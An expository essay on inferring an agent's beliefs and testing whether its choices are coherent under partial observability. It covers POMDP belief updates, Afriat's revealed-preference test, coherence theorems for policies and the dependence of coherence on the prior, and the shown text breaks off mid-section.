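# Inferring an agent's beliefs and testing its coherence when it cannot see the whole state of the world

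## What are a hidden-state decision problem, a belief state and a revealed preference?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or should choose, among the actions available to them. An agent may be a person, a firm, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Agents rarely see everything that affects the outcome of an action. A doctor, for example, sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself. Such an agent acts on its beliefs about what it cannot see, so anyone judging its choices has to know or guess those beliefs. A doctor who gives the wrong drug despite good evidence against it has blundered, but one whose evidence all favored the drug was unlucky.

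Researchers in operations research and artificial intelligence start from an agent's beliefs and goals and work out which action is best. Economists have mostly worked in the other direction, inferring preferences from observed choices. Together, these approaches raise the questions of whether an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its actions, and whether its choices are consistent with any single set of beliefs and goals.

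### When the agent sees the state

The simplest model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on anything earlier. The agent always knows the current state, though it may be very unsure what its actions will do.

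The agent's aim is the largest expected sum of rewards. If the process has no fixed end, the usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. (The arithmetic is the same as for a process that has a chance $1-\gamma$ of stopping at every step.) A rule that assigns actions to situations is a policy, and in an MDP the situation is simply the current state. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

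$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

which is to say that the best action trades off what it pays now against the value of the states it may lead to. In the discounted case with no fixed end, one policy of this kind is best from every starting state. The agent needs no memory, because the state in front of it already holds everything that matters.

### When the state is hidden

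Kaelbling and colleagues open their paper with a robot that navigates a large office building with poor eyesight. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to it. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance that it is on the fifth. If it acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, even though some of those places require different moves.

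A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. It keeps the four parts of an MDP and adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has brought the world to state $s'$. The textbook chapter *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, also lists a probability distribution over starting states. Much of the later argument depends on this distribution, which is the prior, or the probabilities the agent gives to the hidden states before it has observed anything.

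The agent must choose its actions using only its model of the problem and its history. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a paper on planning methods, writes the history as $h_t=(a_0,y_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y_t)$, an alternating record of actions $a$ and observations $y$. A policy is then a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. The history needs to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, points out that in some systems a window of recent observations, without the accompanying actions, does not determine the probabilities of the hidden states. For example, a robot that remembers seeing three identical corridors, but not whether it was walking or standing still, cannot determine the probabilities of its possible locations.

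Histories make an unwieldy basis for action, since they grow without limit and the number of possible ones grows exponentially with their length. The standard remedy is to boil the history down to a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states that Bayes' rule gives from the prior and the history. Write $b(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ under the current belief. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, its new belief is

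$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the two steps of this calculation prediction and update. In the prediction step, the sum applies the transition function to the old belief to find how likely each state is after the action. In the update step, the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

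Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. An agent that tries to move past either end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts with probability one third on each cell other than the goal. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The two observations are identical, but the agent still learns a good deal from the second, because a move east from the second cell would probably have reached the goal.

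The agent can safely throw the history away and keep only these probabilities. If two different histories lead to the same belief, then, as Kim puts the standard result, they also lead to the same probabilities for all future states, observations and costs, whatever the agent goes on to do. Remembering which history happened would therefore not help the agent. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

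A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs, called the belief MDP. The agent always knows its own belief, so the state of this MDP is not hidden. The reward for an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ over the hidden states, weighted by $b(s)$, and the transitions follow from the update formula and the probability of each observation. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) states that this result holds for finite-horizon problems and a large class of discounted infinite-horizon problems.

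Translating a POMDP into a belief MDP does not reveal the hidden state. In an example from *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability* (Kori and Watanabe, 2026), the agent's first action gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states that look the same. The best second action gives a reward of 2 in one state and 0 in the other. The agent can therefore expect a total reward of at most 2, in both the POMDP and its belief MDP. If it could tell the two states apart, it could expect 2.5. The belief MDP is also hard to solve exactly, because even with only two hidden states there is a continuum of possible beliefs.

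When judging an agent from outside, it matters whether the agent's model of the world is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent in a belief MDP seems to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in good states. They answer that its beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so its expected reward is also the true one. If the model is wrong, or the agent starts from a bad prior, the two can differ. Bayes' rule still yields a belief, and there is still a best action given that belief, but that action may be a poor one in the actual world.

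### The two doors

The running example is a small POMDP. An agent faces two closed doors. A hazard lies behind one of them, with even odds for left and right. Before choosing, the agent receives free signals, but it does not control how many. Each signal indicates that one door is safe and is right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The agent can then open the door that the signals favour, for a gain $g$ if the door is safe and a loss $l$ if it is not, or walk away with 0.

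The hazard stays put, so the prediction step changes nothing and only Bayes' rule is at work. If $n$ more signals have pointed to one door than to the other, the probability that the favoured door is safe is

$$p_n=\frac{q^n}{q^n+(1-q)^n}.$$

Opening that door is worth $p\,g-(1-p)\,l$ on average, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. If $q=0.85$, $g=10$ and $l=100$, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.909.

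| Lead of one door over the other, in signals | Probability that the favoured door is safe | Average payoff from opening it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | walk away |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | walk away |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | open |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | open |

So the agent opens after two agreeing signals but not after one, because an 85% chance of safety is too low when the loss is ten times the gain. The example also shows how an agent can use a belief state in place of a history. An agent that has heard "left, left" and one that has heard "left, right, left, left" have different pasts but the same belief, so the same choice is best for both.

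The numbers are adapted from the tiger problem in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper. In the original version, the agent loses 1 unit of reward each time it listens, may listen as often as it likes, and cannot leave. After it opens a door, the tiger moves at random and the game continues. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If the accuracy of listening drops from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rises to five.

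An agent can follow that policy by keeping a tally that moves up and down, without storing a probability anywhere. Kaelbling and colleagues draw the policy as a graph with a handful of nodes and a pointer to the current one. Given an even prior and signals of known accuracy, a tally of two corresponds to a belief of 0.97, and we can describe the agent as having that belief. Whether it has a belief in any stronger sense depends on how it works internally, which good behaviour alone does not show.

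### What economists read from choices

So far we have derived choices from beliefs and payoffs. Economists usually observe only the choices, such as a household's purchases, and not the tastes behind them. Under revealed preference, they infer tastes from purchases. If a shopper bought one basket when another was affordable, the economist infers that the shopper preferred the basket they bought.

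*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the revealed preference programme to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Utility, a number meant to represent how well off a person would be with each bundle of goods, seemed impossible to measure, so Samuelson wanted to remove it from economics and work only from restrictions on observable choices. He partly succeeded. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that stronger restrictions than Samuelson's had exactly the same consequences for demand as the utility theory they were meant to replace. The programme thus became a set of tools for deriving utility functions from choices, somewhat contrary to Samuelson's original intention.

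The most widely used tool goes back to Afriat's *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), published in a journal in 1967. It takes a finite list of purchases at known prices and tests whether someone maximising a utility function could have made them. Finding such a function is called rationalising the data.

The following list of purchases fails because no utility function that rises with the quantity of goods can fit it. On Monday apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, and a shopper buys three apples and one loaf, for 7. On Tuesday apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and the same shopper buys one apple and three loaves, again for 7. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 5 at Monday's prices, so on Monday the shopper could have bought it and spent the remaining 2 on a little more of both goods. If more is better, Monday's basket must have had the higher utility. But Monday's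 basket would also have cost only 5 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket must have had the higher utility, which is a contradiction.

The requirement that utility rise with quantity is essential. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant utility function rationalises any data. If a shopper could be indifferent between all baskets, any choice would be consistent with that indifference, so data can fail the test only because the economist rules it out in advance. Any test of an agent's coherence needs a similar restriction.

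With that restriction, Afriat's theorem gives an exact test. Call one basket revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. A cycle is a chain of baskets, each revealed preferred to the next, in which the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The data can come from a shopper who always prefers more to less if and only if they contain no cycle, a condition economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A maximiser obviously satisfies this condition, but it is surprising that the absence of cycles is enough.

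The proof also supplies a recipe. One looks for a utility level $u^t$ and a positive weight $\lambda^t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t),$$

where $x^t$ is the basket and $p^t$ the prices on occasion $t$. This is a linear programming problem, which a computer solves easily. If a solution exists, the function $U(x)=\min_t\,[\,u^t+\lambda^t p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\,]$ rationalises every purchase on the list. It is also continuous, concave and strictly increasing, so purchase data that pass the test can never show that the shopper's utility lacked these convenient properties.

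### Belief and utility in a single choice

Shopping is an easy case to analyze. As Beck remarks, models of consumer choice usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about the goods on offer. A shopper buying apples, for example, knows that they are apples. The economist can leave beliefs out of the analysis because the model assumes they are all correct.

Without that assumption, the inference from choice to preference fails. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. An onlooker who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam will eat. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. That seems more than the argument requires, because Sam's choice is still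 evidence about Sam's tastes for anyone who knows that Sam thought the wasabi was avocado cream.

A defender of revealed preference can try to include the agent's beliefs in the definition of preference. Preferring falafel to kebab would then mean choosing falafel when one believes it is falafel. Beck, following the philosopher Francesco Guala, answers that this brings back the unobservable mental states that Samuelson wanted to do without. Defining beliefs by behaviour has a similar problem, because one can derive an agent's beliefs from what it does only if one already knows what it wants.

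In the two-door problem, the agent opens the favoured door when $p>l/(g+l)$. The left side is the agent's belief, and the right side reflects what it wants and fears. An onlooker who sees the door open learns only that the left side was larger, not how large either side was. An agent that opens the door after only one signal may overestimate how reliable the signals are, or it may mind the hazard less than a loss of 100 would suggest.

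## What does coherence require when the agent can see the state?

If the agent sees the whole state, an observer has to infer only its goals, not its beliefs about the state. An observer who knows the agent's entire policy can always find a goal that makes that policy optimal, unless something restricts which goals are allowed.

The proof is short. Take any policy $\pi$ and define a reward function that pays the agent for following it:

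$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and it receives less if it departs from $\pi$. If the policy depends on the history, the reward can too. Ruling out indifference, as economists do, does not help here, because this reward function strongly favours whatever the agent does.

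Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation to argue that we learn nothing about an agent's behaviour from being told that it maximises expected utility. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates his argument to dispute it, and lists Richard Ngo among those who agree with him. Her example is a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function might give 1 for making exactly the right twitch after each possible history of the world, and 0 for anything else. In a more ordinary case, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has wasted money if they care only about where they end up, but not if they wanted a few days in Paris.

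So anyone testing for coherence has to specify in advance what the agent's utility may depend on. A policy then passes the test if it is optimal for some utility function of that kind, other than one that is indifferent between everything.

### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) let utility depend only on the state of the world at some final time $T$. The world is a deterministic MDP, so the current state and action determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, and the theorem identifies which ones.

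The proof starts at the end and works backwards. Write $V(s,T)$ for the value of final state $s$. The value of being in state $s$ at an earlier time is the best final value the agent can still reach from there:

$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'\text{ reachable from }s}V(s',t+1).$$

This is the MDP value equation from the previous section without the reward term or discounting. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest $V$ within reach.

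Suppose two states at time $t-1$ can each reach both A and B at time $t$. The policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies $V(A,t)\ge V(B,t)$ and the second implies $V(B,t)\ge V(A,t)$, so the two values must be equal. The value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and the same goes for B. So if the policy reaches different final states from A and B, those final states must have equal value.

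If one conflict implies that final states X and Y have equal value to the agent, and another implies the same of Y and Z, then all three have equal value. If such chains of equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that does not care which one it reaches.

The converse also holds. If the chains leave some final states unlinked, we can group the states that must have equal utility and rank the groups by the policy's choices between them. The ranking contains no cycles, because groups in a cycle would have to be equal and would already have been merged. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function for which the policy is optimal. In Afriat's theorem about shoppers, the absence of cycles is likewise enough to build a utility function.

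Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that always stays put in a world with three states, 1, 2 and 3, where every state can reach every other. At the last step, an agent in state 1 could move to 2 or 3 but stays, so 1 must be at least as good as the others. The same reasoning applies to states 2 and 3, so all three are equally good, and the policy is incoherent. A policy of always moving to state 2 is coherent, since it is optimal for an agent that likes state 2 best.

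The theorem rules out fewer policies than this example might suggest. In a fully connected world with ten states, the agent can still reach any final state on its last move, so only that move matters. A policy fails only if its last move sends the ten states to ten different states. Of the $10^{10}$ possible rules for the last move, only $10!$, about 3.6 million, do this, so a policy chosen at random is coherent with probability 99.96%. Most of these policies pass because the theorem lets the agent be indifferent between many final states, as long as it is not indifferent between all of them. If the theorem allowed no ties between final states, the last move would have to lead to the same state from everywhere, and only one random policy in a billion would pass.

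Real agents are rarely exactly optimal, but this is a smaller problem. If the policy only has to be within $\epsilon$ of optimal, a conflict between A and B implies that their values differ by at most about $\epsilon$. The rest of the argument still holds, but the errors accumulate.

### Where the theorem gets its content

The theorem depends on the assumption that there are no rewards before the end. With rewards at every step, $R_\pi$ would make the stay-put policy optimal again. A person who stays put because moving is tiresome is not being foolish, and is incoherent under the theorem only because it leaves the effort of moving out of their utility. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a policy that fails the test can still maximise utility, but only a utility dominated by short-range concerns. The theorem is informative about agents that act now for the sake of something much later. Wentworth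 and Lorell would also allow some rewards along the way, provided there are long stretches without any.

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* pointed out that the theorem is empty if the agent always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same place, and a coauthor agreed. Each final state then has only one path to it, so every path is the best way to reach its final state. An observer who watches a single run in any deterministic world has a related problem. The agent is in only one state at a time, so the observer never sees two conflicting choices, and the agent may simply have wanted the state it ended up in. To find incoherence, the observer needs the policy itself or many runs from different starting points.

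Another reader asked about a building with two prize rooms, A and B, which people can enter from the front or from the side. An agent that goes to room A from the front and to room B from the side is incoherent, unless it values the rooms equally. But if the state includes a record of how the agent came in, "room A from the front" and "room A from the side" are different final states, so the paths never merge and the agent's choices no longer conflict. If the state records everything, any preference about the past, such as never telling a lie, becomes a preference about the final state, and the theorem again permits any behaviour.

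One reply in the same discussion was that records can usually be falsified, so real paths do merge as far as anyone can measure. That seems right for ledgers and diaries but less convincing for physics, where tiny traces of the past may survive in the motion of air molecules. The author answered that no real agent observes such traces, while the theorem assumes an agent that sees the entire state. The choice of what counts as a state is therefore part of the test, and an observer who defines states in too much detail will never find any incoherence.

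Another complaint was that the theorem assumes much of what coherence theorems usually try to prove. The classical results derive a utility function from preferences that obey certain axioms, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start with utilities on outcomes. This would be a serious flaw if they were trying to show that capable agents must have goals about the far future, but their theorem only sorts policies by whether such a goal could explain them.

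Wentworth and Lorell's proof also avoids a dispute about older arguments for coherence, which often warn that a trader could take all of an incoherent agent's money. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the theorems cited for these arguments do not prove what people claim. Wentworth and Lorell's proof does not involve a trader or exploiter.

Grace makes a different argument against Shah, that an agent does not necessarily have a goal just because an observer can fit that goal to its behaviour. She imagines a shopping assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. Perhaps the assistant likes agreeing to things, in which case it has done well. But if it wants its user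 to have money and a good membership, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. On this view, coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and what is inside the agent, so an observer who invents a fitting goal has shown little about whether the agent is coherent.

She also objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others without ruling any out.

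### Measuring how coherent a policy is

Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, put a number on this idea. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. One is to pick an action for each state with equal probabilities, ignoring goals altogether. The other is to draw a random reward for every transition, evenly between −1 and 1, and then solve for the optimal policy. The coherence of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

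$$C(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{rewards sampled, then solved})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{policies sampled uniformly})}.$$

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, but some are optimal for many more than others, and these score above 1.

In a world with two states, A and B, the agent can stay or switch at each step. This gives four policies, each with probability ¼ under uniform sampling. If the discount factor is very close to 1, the best policy depends only on which loop earns the most reward in the long run: staying in A, staying in B, or alternating. Alternating earns the average of two random rewards, which is less likely to be very high than the single random reward from staying in either state, and it is the best loop with probability 7/24.

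| Policy | Optimal for unequal final values? | Probability with sampled rewards | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | yes | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Always go to B | yes | 0.354 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | no | 0.292 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | no | 0 | 0 |

The two tests agree about the policy that always stays, which would require the two rewards for staying to be exactly equal. They disagree about the policy that always switches. That policy is incoherent under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but it scores above average here because rewards can be attached to the moves themselves.

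This measure, like the theorem, can distinguish between policies only if the agent takes future rewards into account. At a discount factor of 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward in each state. Since the rewards are independent draws, every action is equally likely to have the largest reward, and all policies score exactly 1.

In larger worlds the ratio is hard to compute directly. Ten states and four actions already give $4^{10}$ policies, just over a million, and any one of them is optimal for only a tiny share of reward functions. Xu, Ngo and Soto estimate the ratio indirectly. Flip a fair coin, and draw a policy by sampling rewards if it lands heads or by uniform sampling if it lands tails. Let $p$ be the probability that the coin landed heads, given that the policy drawn was $\pi_0$. By Bayes' rule,

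$$p=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{rewards})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{rewards})+P(\pi_0\mid\text{uniform})},\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(\pi_0)=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The coherence score is the odds that the policy came from a reward function. We can estimate $p$ by generating many policies both ways and training a classifier to tell them apart.

The experiment used 10,000 deterministic MDPs, each with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had at least one action that left the agent where it was. A random number of transitions had random rewards and the rest had none, on the grounds that a goal concerning only a few transitions is simpler. Half of the MDPs were paired with an optimal policy and the other half with a random one. The classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, took features of the policy and the MDP as input, but not the rewards.

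The most predictive feature was the number of states in which the policy stays put forever, followed by the number of onward moves available from the states it visits, and then how long it takes to enter a loop. Policies that stayed put more often were less likely to have come from a reward function, while those with more onward moves available were more likely to. This makes sense because staying in a mediocre state is rarely optimal when a better one is within reach, whereas a random policy will stay put in at least a quarter of states on average. Combining the features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

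The authors admit that their model is "somewhat hacky". They chose uniform distributions for convenience, and a different discount factor or degree of sparsity could change the results. Their classifiers could not distinguish policies optimal for sparse rewards from policies optimal for dense ones. The method also worked less well in MDPs with less structure. When they made the transition probabilities random and solved for 10,000 reward functions, no optimal policy came up more than three times, and they concluded that the optimal policies were distributed roughly uniformly. This is weak evidence if these MDPs were as large as the others, because with a million possible policies, 10,000 draws would contain few repeats even if some policies were several times more likely than others.

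*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) tests the method on Taxi, a simple computer game with 500 states in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. Unlike in the small MDPs, the classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards. Xu and Rivera then checked the classifiers against Wentworth's earlier definition in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which counts a policy as coherent if some value function fits it with no immediate payoffs. They changed 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies so that the cab got stuck in loops. The altered policies were incoherent by Wentworth's definition, but the classifiers scored them about as highly as the originals. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were mostly measuring how often a policy stays put.

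They also questioned the definition. If there are no immediate payoffs, the gap between the value of an action and the discounted value of the best next action should be near zero, but it grew during training. They concluded that assuming zero payoffs is "a very strong assumption". The assumption does not fit Taxi, where every ordinary move carries a penalty of 1. Even in a perfectly trained agent, the gap would equal the size of the immediate reward, so training could never have closed it. The result shows that Taxi has none of the reward-free stretches that Wentworth's definition needs, but it is little evidence about whether the trained cab was coherent.

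All of this work assumes that the agent sees the true state. Xu and Rivera leave the extension to belief states for future research. Wentworth and Lorell say that random transitions would be easy to add to their theorem, but that uncertainty about the current state "completely destroys the proof".

In the two-door problem, suppose the hazard is behind the left door. An agent that has heard two signals favouring the right door opens the right one. If it has instead heard two misleading signals favouring the left door, it opens the left one. The true state, the options and the agent's goal are the same in both cases, and the agent has made no mistake, yet it makes opposite choices. A value function over true states cannot represent this, because the agent's best choice depends on what it has heard. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem that derives the agent's implied probabilities, as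 well as its values, from its policy. They describe deriving the probabilities too as adding a whole new dimension to the problem.

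## What does coherence require when the agent cannot see the state?

The agent opens the safe door after two correct signals and the other door after two misleading ones. An observer who can see the hazard might treat these as opposite choices from the same state. The argument about final states would then imply that the agent values finding the hazard and avoiding it equally, which is wrong because it loses 100 when it finds the hazard and gains 10 when it avoids it. With $q=0.85$, both signals are misleading in 2.25% of runs, so any sensible agent will eventually fail this test.

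The observer could instead compare choices only where the agent holds the same belief. This works in principle, because the belief MDP has no hidden state. But the agent's belief depends on its prior and on how reliable it thinks the signals are, and the observer sees neither. The observer would also have to require that the value of reaching a belief equals the average value of the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities under that belief. Otherwise an agent that values certainty for its own sake, regardless of outcomes, could pass the test.

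It is simpler to judge whole policies by their expected outcomes. To do that, we first need to know which policies the agent could have followed.

### Memory and randomising

Unlike an agent that sees the state, one that cannot see it usually needs memory. A two-door agent cannot wait for two matching signals if it forgets each one when the next arrives. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) studies agents that keep only a limited summary of the history and update it with each observation. It shows that a summary is as good as the whole history if it determines the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. The belief state meets both conditions, but a window of recent observations often does not.

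One of their examples is an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which isn't enough to tell it which action is right. An agent that counts its steps can always act correctly, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it earns 10 in total. The best fixed rule from colours to actions earns about 4, because it repeatedly gets two cells right, then makes a mistake and returns to the start.

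Limited memory can also make it worthwhile to randomise. For example, suppose a lock opens if the agent presses button A and then button B. The agent gets two presses, but it sees nothing, remembers nothing and has no clock. Without randomising, it must press the same button both times, so it never opens the lock. If it tosses a coin to choose each press, it succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent that remembered its first press would succeed every time without a coin.

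An agent that remembers everything never gains by randomising. By Kuhn's theorem, it could get the same results by picking a deterministic policy at random at the start, and the average of several policies cannot beat the best of them. This does not work for the forgetful agent at the lock, because picking between "always A" and "always B" at the start fails every time. Sinha and Mahajan also prove that an agent with a clock gains nothing by randomising, however little else it remembers.

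If an optimal agent with perfect memory sometimes does one thing and sometimes another after the same history, an observer can infer that the two options are equally good for it. The observer cannot infer this if the agent is forgetful, because randomising may then be strictly better than any fixed choice.

An agent can also store information in its surroundings. Suppose a pebble lies in front of the two doors. The agent pushes it one step towards whichever door each signal favours, and opens a door once the pebble is two steps from the middle. It follows the same policy as an agent that keeps a tally in its head, but without remembering anything. The agent cares where the pebble is only because the position affects what it will do later. An observer who looks only at single moves will see it push the pebble left in one run and right in another, with the hazard in the same place both times,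 and may wrongly conclude that its preferences about the pebble are inconsistent.

### Coherence for a given prior and model

Now fix the agent's prior $b_0$, its model of the world and a finite list of possible final outcomes. Suppose also that the agent acts for a limited number of steps and remembers everything. Each policy $\pi$ then gives every outcome $x$ a probability,

$$P_\pi(x)=\sum_s b_0(s)\,\Pr(x\mid s,\pi).$$

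Let $K$ be the set of distributions over outcomes that the agent can achieve with some policy. The agent can choose between two policies at random at the start, so $K$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and every corner of $K$ comes from one of them.

The first definition of coherence takes the prior and model as given. A policy is coherent relative to them if it maximises expected utility $\sum_x u(x)P_\pi(x)$ for some utility function $u$ that is not constant on $K$, meaning that at least two achievable distributions differ in expected utility. A utility function can vary between outcomes and still fail this condition. For example, if the outcomes include tomorrow's weather, which the agent cannot affect, an agent that cares only about sunshine is indifferent between all its policies.

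There is a geometric test for this. A policy is coherent exactly when its distribution does not lie in the relative interior of $K$. The relative interior is what remains of $K$ after we remove its edges, measured within the smallest flat space that contains $K$. (If $K$ is a line segment, for example, its relative interior is the segment without its endpoints.)

To see why an interior policy fails, suppose $P_\pi$ is in the relative interior and maximises expected utility for some $u$. Take any other achievable distribution $P$. Because $P_\pi$ is not on an edge, we can start at $P$, go through $P_\pi$ and continue a little further without leaving $K$. This leads to

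$$P'=P_\pi+\epsilon\,(P_\pi-P)$$

for some small positive $\epsilon$. Expected utility is linear, so if $P$ were worse than $P_\pi$, then $P'$ would be better than $P_\pi$, which is impossible. So $P$ is exactly as good as $P_\pi$. The same holds for every $P$ in $K$, so $u$ is constant on $K$.

For the converse, suppose $P_\pi$ is on the edge of $K$. Since $K$ is convex, the supporting hyperplane theorem gives a flat surface that touches $K$ at $P_\pi$ and has all of $K$ on one side, without containing all of it. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives a number for each outcome. If we use these numbers as utilities, no achievable distribution has higher expected utility than $P_\pi$, and at least one has lower.

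The distributions in the relative interior are also exactly those the agent could get by picking a deterministic policy at random, with every such policy having a positive probability. An incoherent agent therefore does exactly as well as some agent that picks its policy this way, by any standard that depends only on outcomes.

This test agrees with the theorem about final states in the case of three states that can all reach one another. If each starting state is equally likely, an agent that always stays put ends in each state with probability one third. This distribution is in the middle of the triangle of achievable distributions, so the policy is incoherent. The exact prior does not matter here, as long as it gives every starting state some probability, because an agent that sees the state can do its best from each one separately. An agent that cannot see the state must often accept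 worse results in one state to get better results in another, and the prior determines how much weight each state gets.

### One signal and two doors

The two-door example with one signal, $q=0.85$ and no option to walk away shows how much depends on the prior. If we count only two outcomes, a safe door and the hazard, a distribution is a probability of success and $K$ is a segment of the number line.

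Under an even prior, an agent succeeds with probability 0.85 if it follows the signal, 0.15 if it opposes the signal, and 0.5 if it always opens the left door. The achievable probabilities run from 0.15 to 0.85, and only the policies at the two ends are coherent, opposing the signal for an agent that wants to find the hazard and following it for one that wants to be safe. Always opening the left door is incoherent because it is not the best policy for either goal.

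Always opening the left door can suit an agent with a different prior. Let $r$ be the agent's prior probability that the hazard is on the right. Always opening the left door succeeds with probability $r$, while following the signal succeeds with probability 0.85. An agent that wants safety therefore does best to ignore the signal and open the left door whenever $r$ is at least 0.85. If $r$ is exactly 0.85, a signal favouring the right door brings the agent's belief to even odds. If $r$ is lower, the same signal makes the right door the safer choice.

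| Policy | Chance of success | Coherent under an even prior? | Coherent under some prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| Oppose the signal | 0.15 | yes, if it wants the hazard | yes, if it wants the hazard |
| Always open the left door | $r$ | no | yes, for example if it wants safety and $r\ge 0.85$ |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | no | no |

This suggests a second definition, in which a policy is coherent relative to a class of priors and models if it is coherent in the first sense under at least one member of the class. The coin-tosser fails this test even if the class includes every prior and every signal accuracy. Swapping the doors in any policy changes its success rate from $p$ to $1-p$, so the achievable rates are always symmetric around 0.5, and the coin-tosser's rate is always in the middle.

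Coherence also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcome records which door the agent opened, always opening the left door is coherent under an even prior, because the agent may like left doors.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* points out that when the state is visible, the conditions for coherence depend on the environment but not on the agent's particular goal. When states are hidden, the conditions also depend on the agent's beliefs about the environment. The first definition suits an engineer who built the agent and knows its prior, or someone who wants to judge the agent by a prior they consider correct. An observer who knows less needs the second definition, but it rules out little behavior unless the class of priors is restricted.

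### How much the permitted class matters

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows this for a test that should be easy. An analyst directly observes the beliefs of a large group of people before and after each receives a private signal. The people all start with the same prior and interpret signals in the same way. The analyst does not know what signals they expected, and asks whether they could all have followed Bayes' rule.

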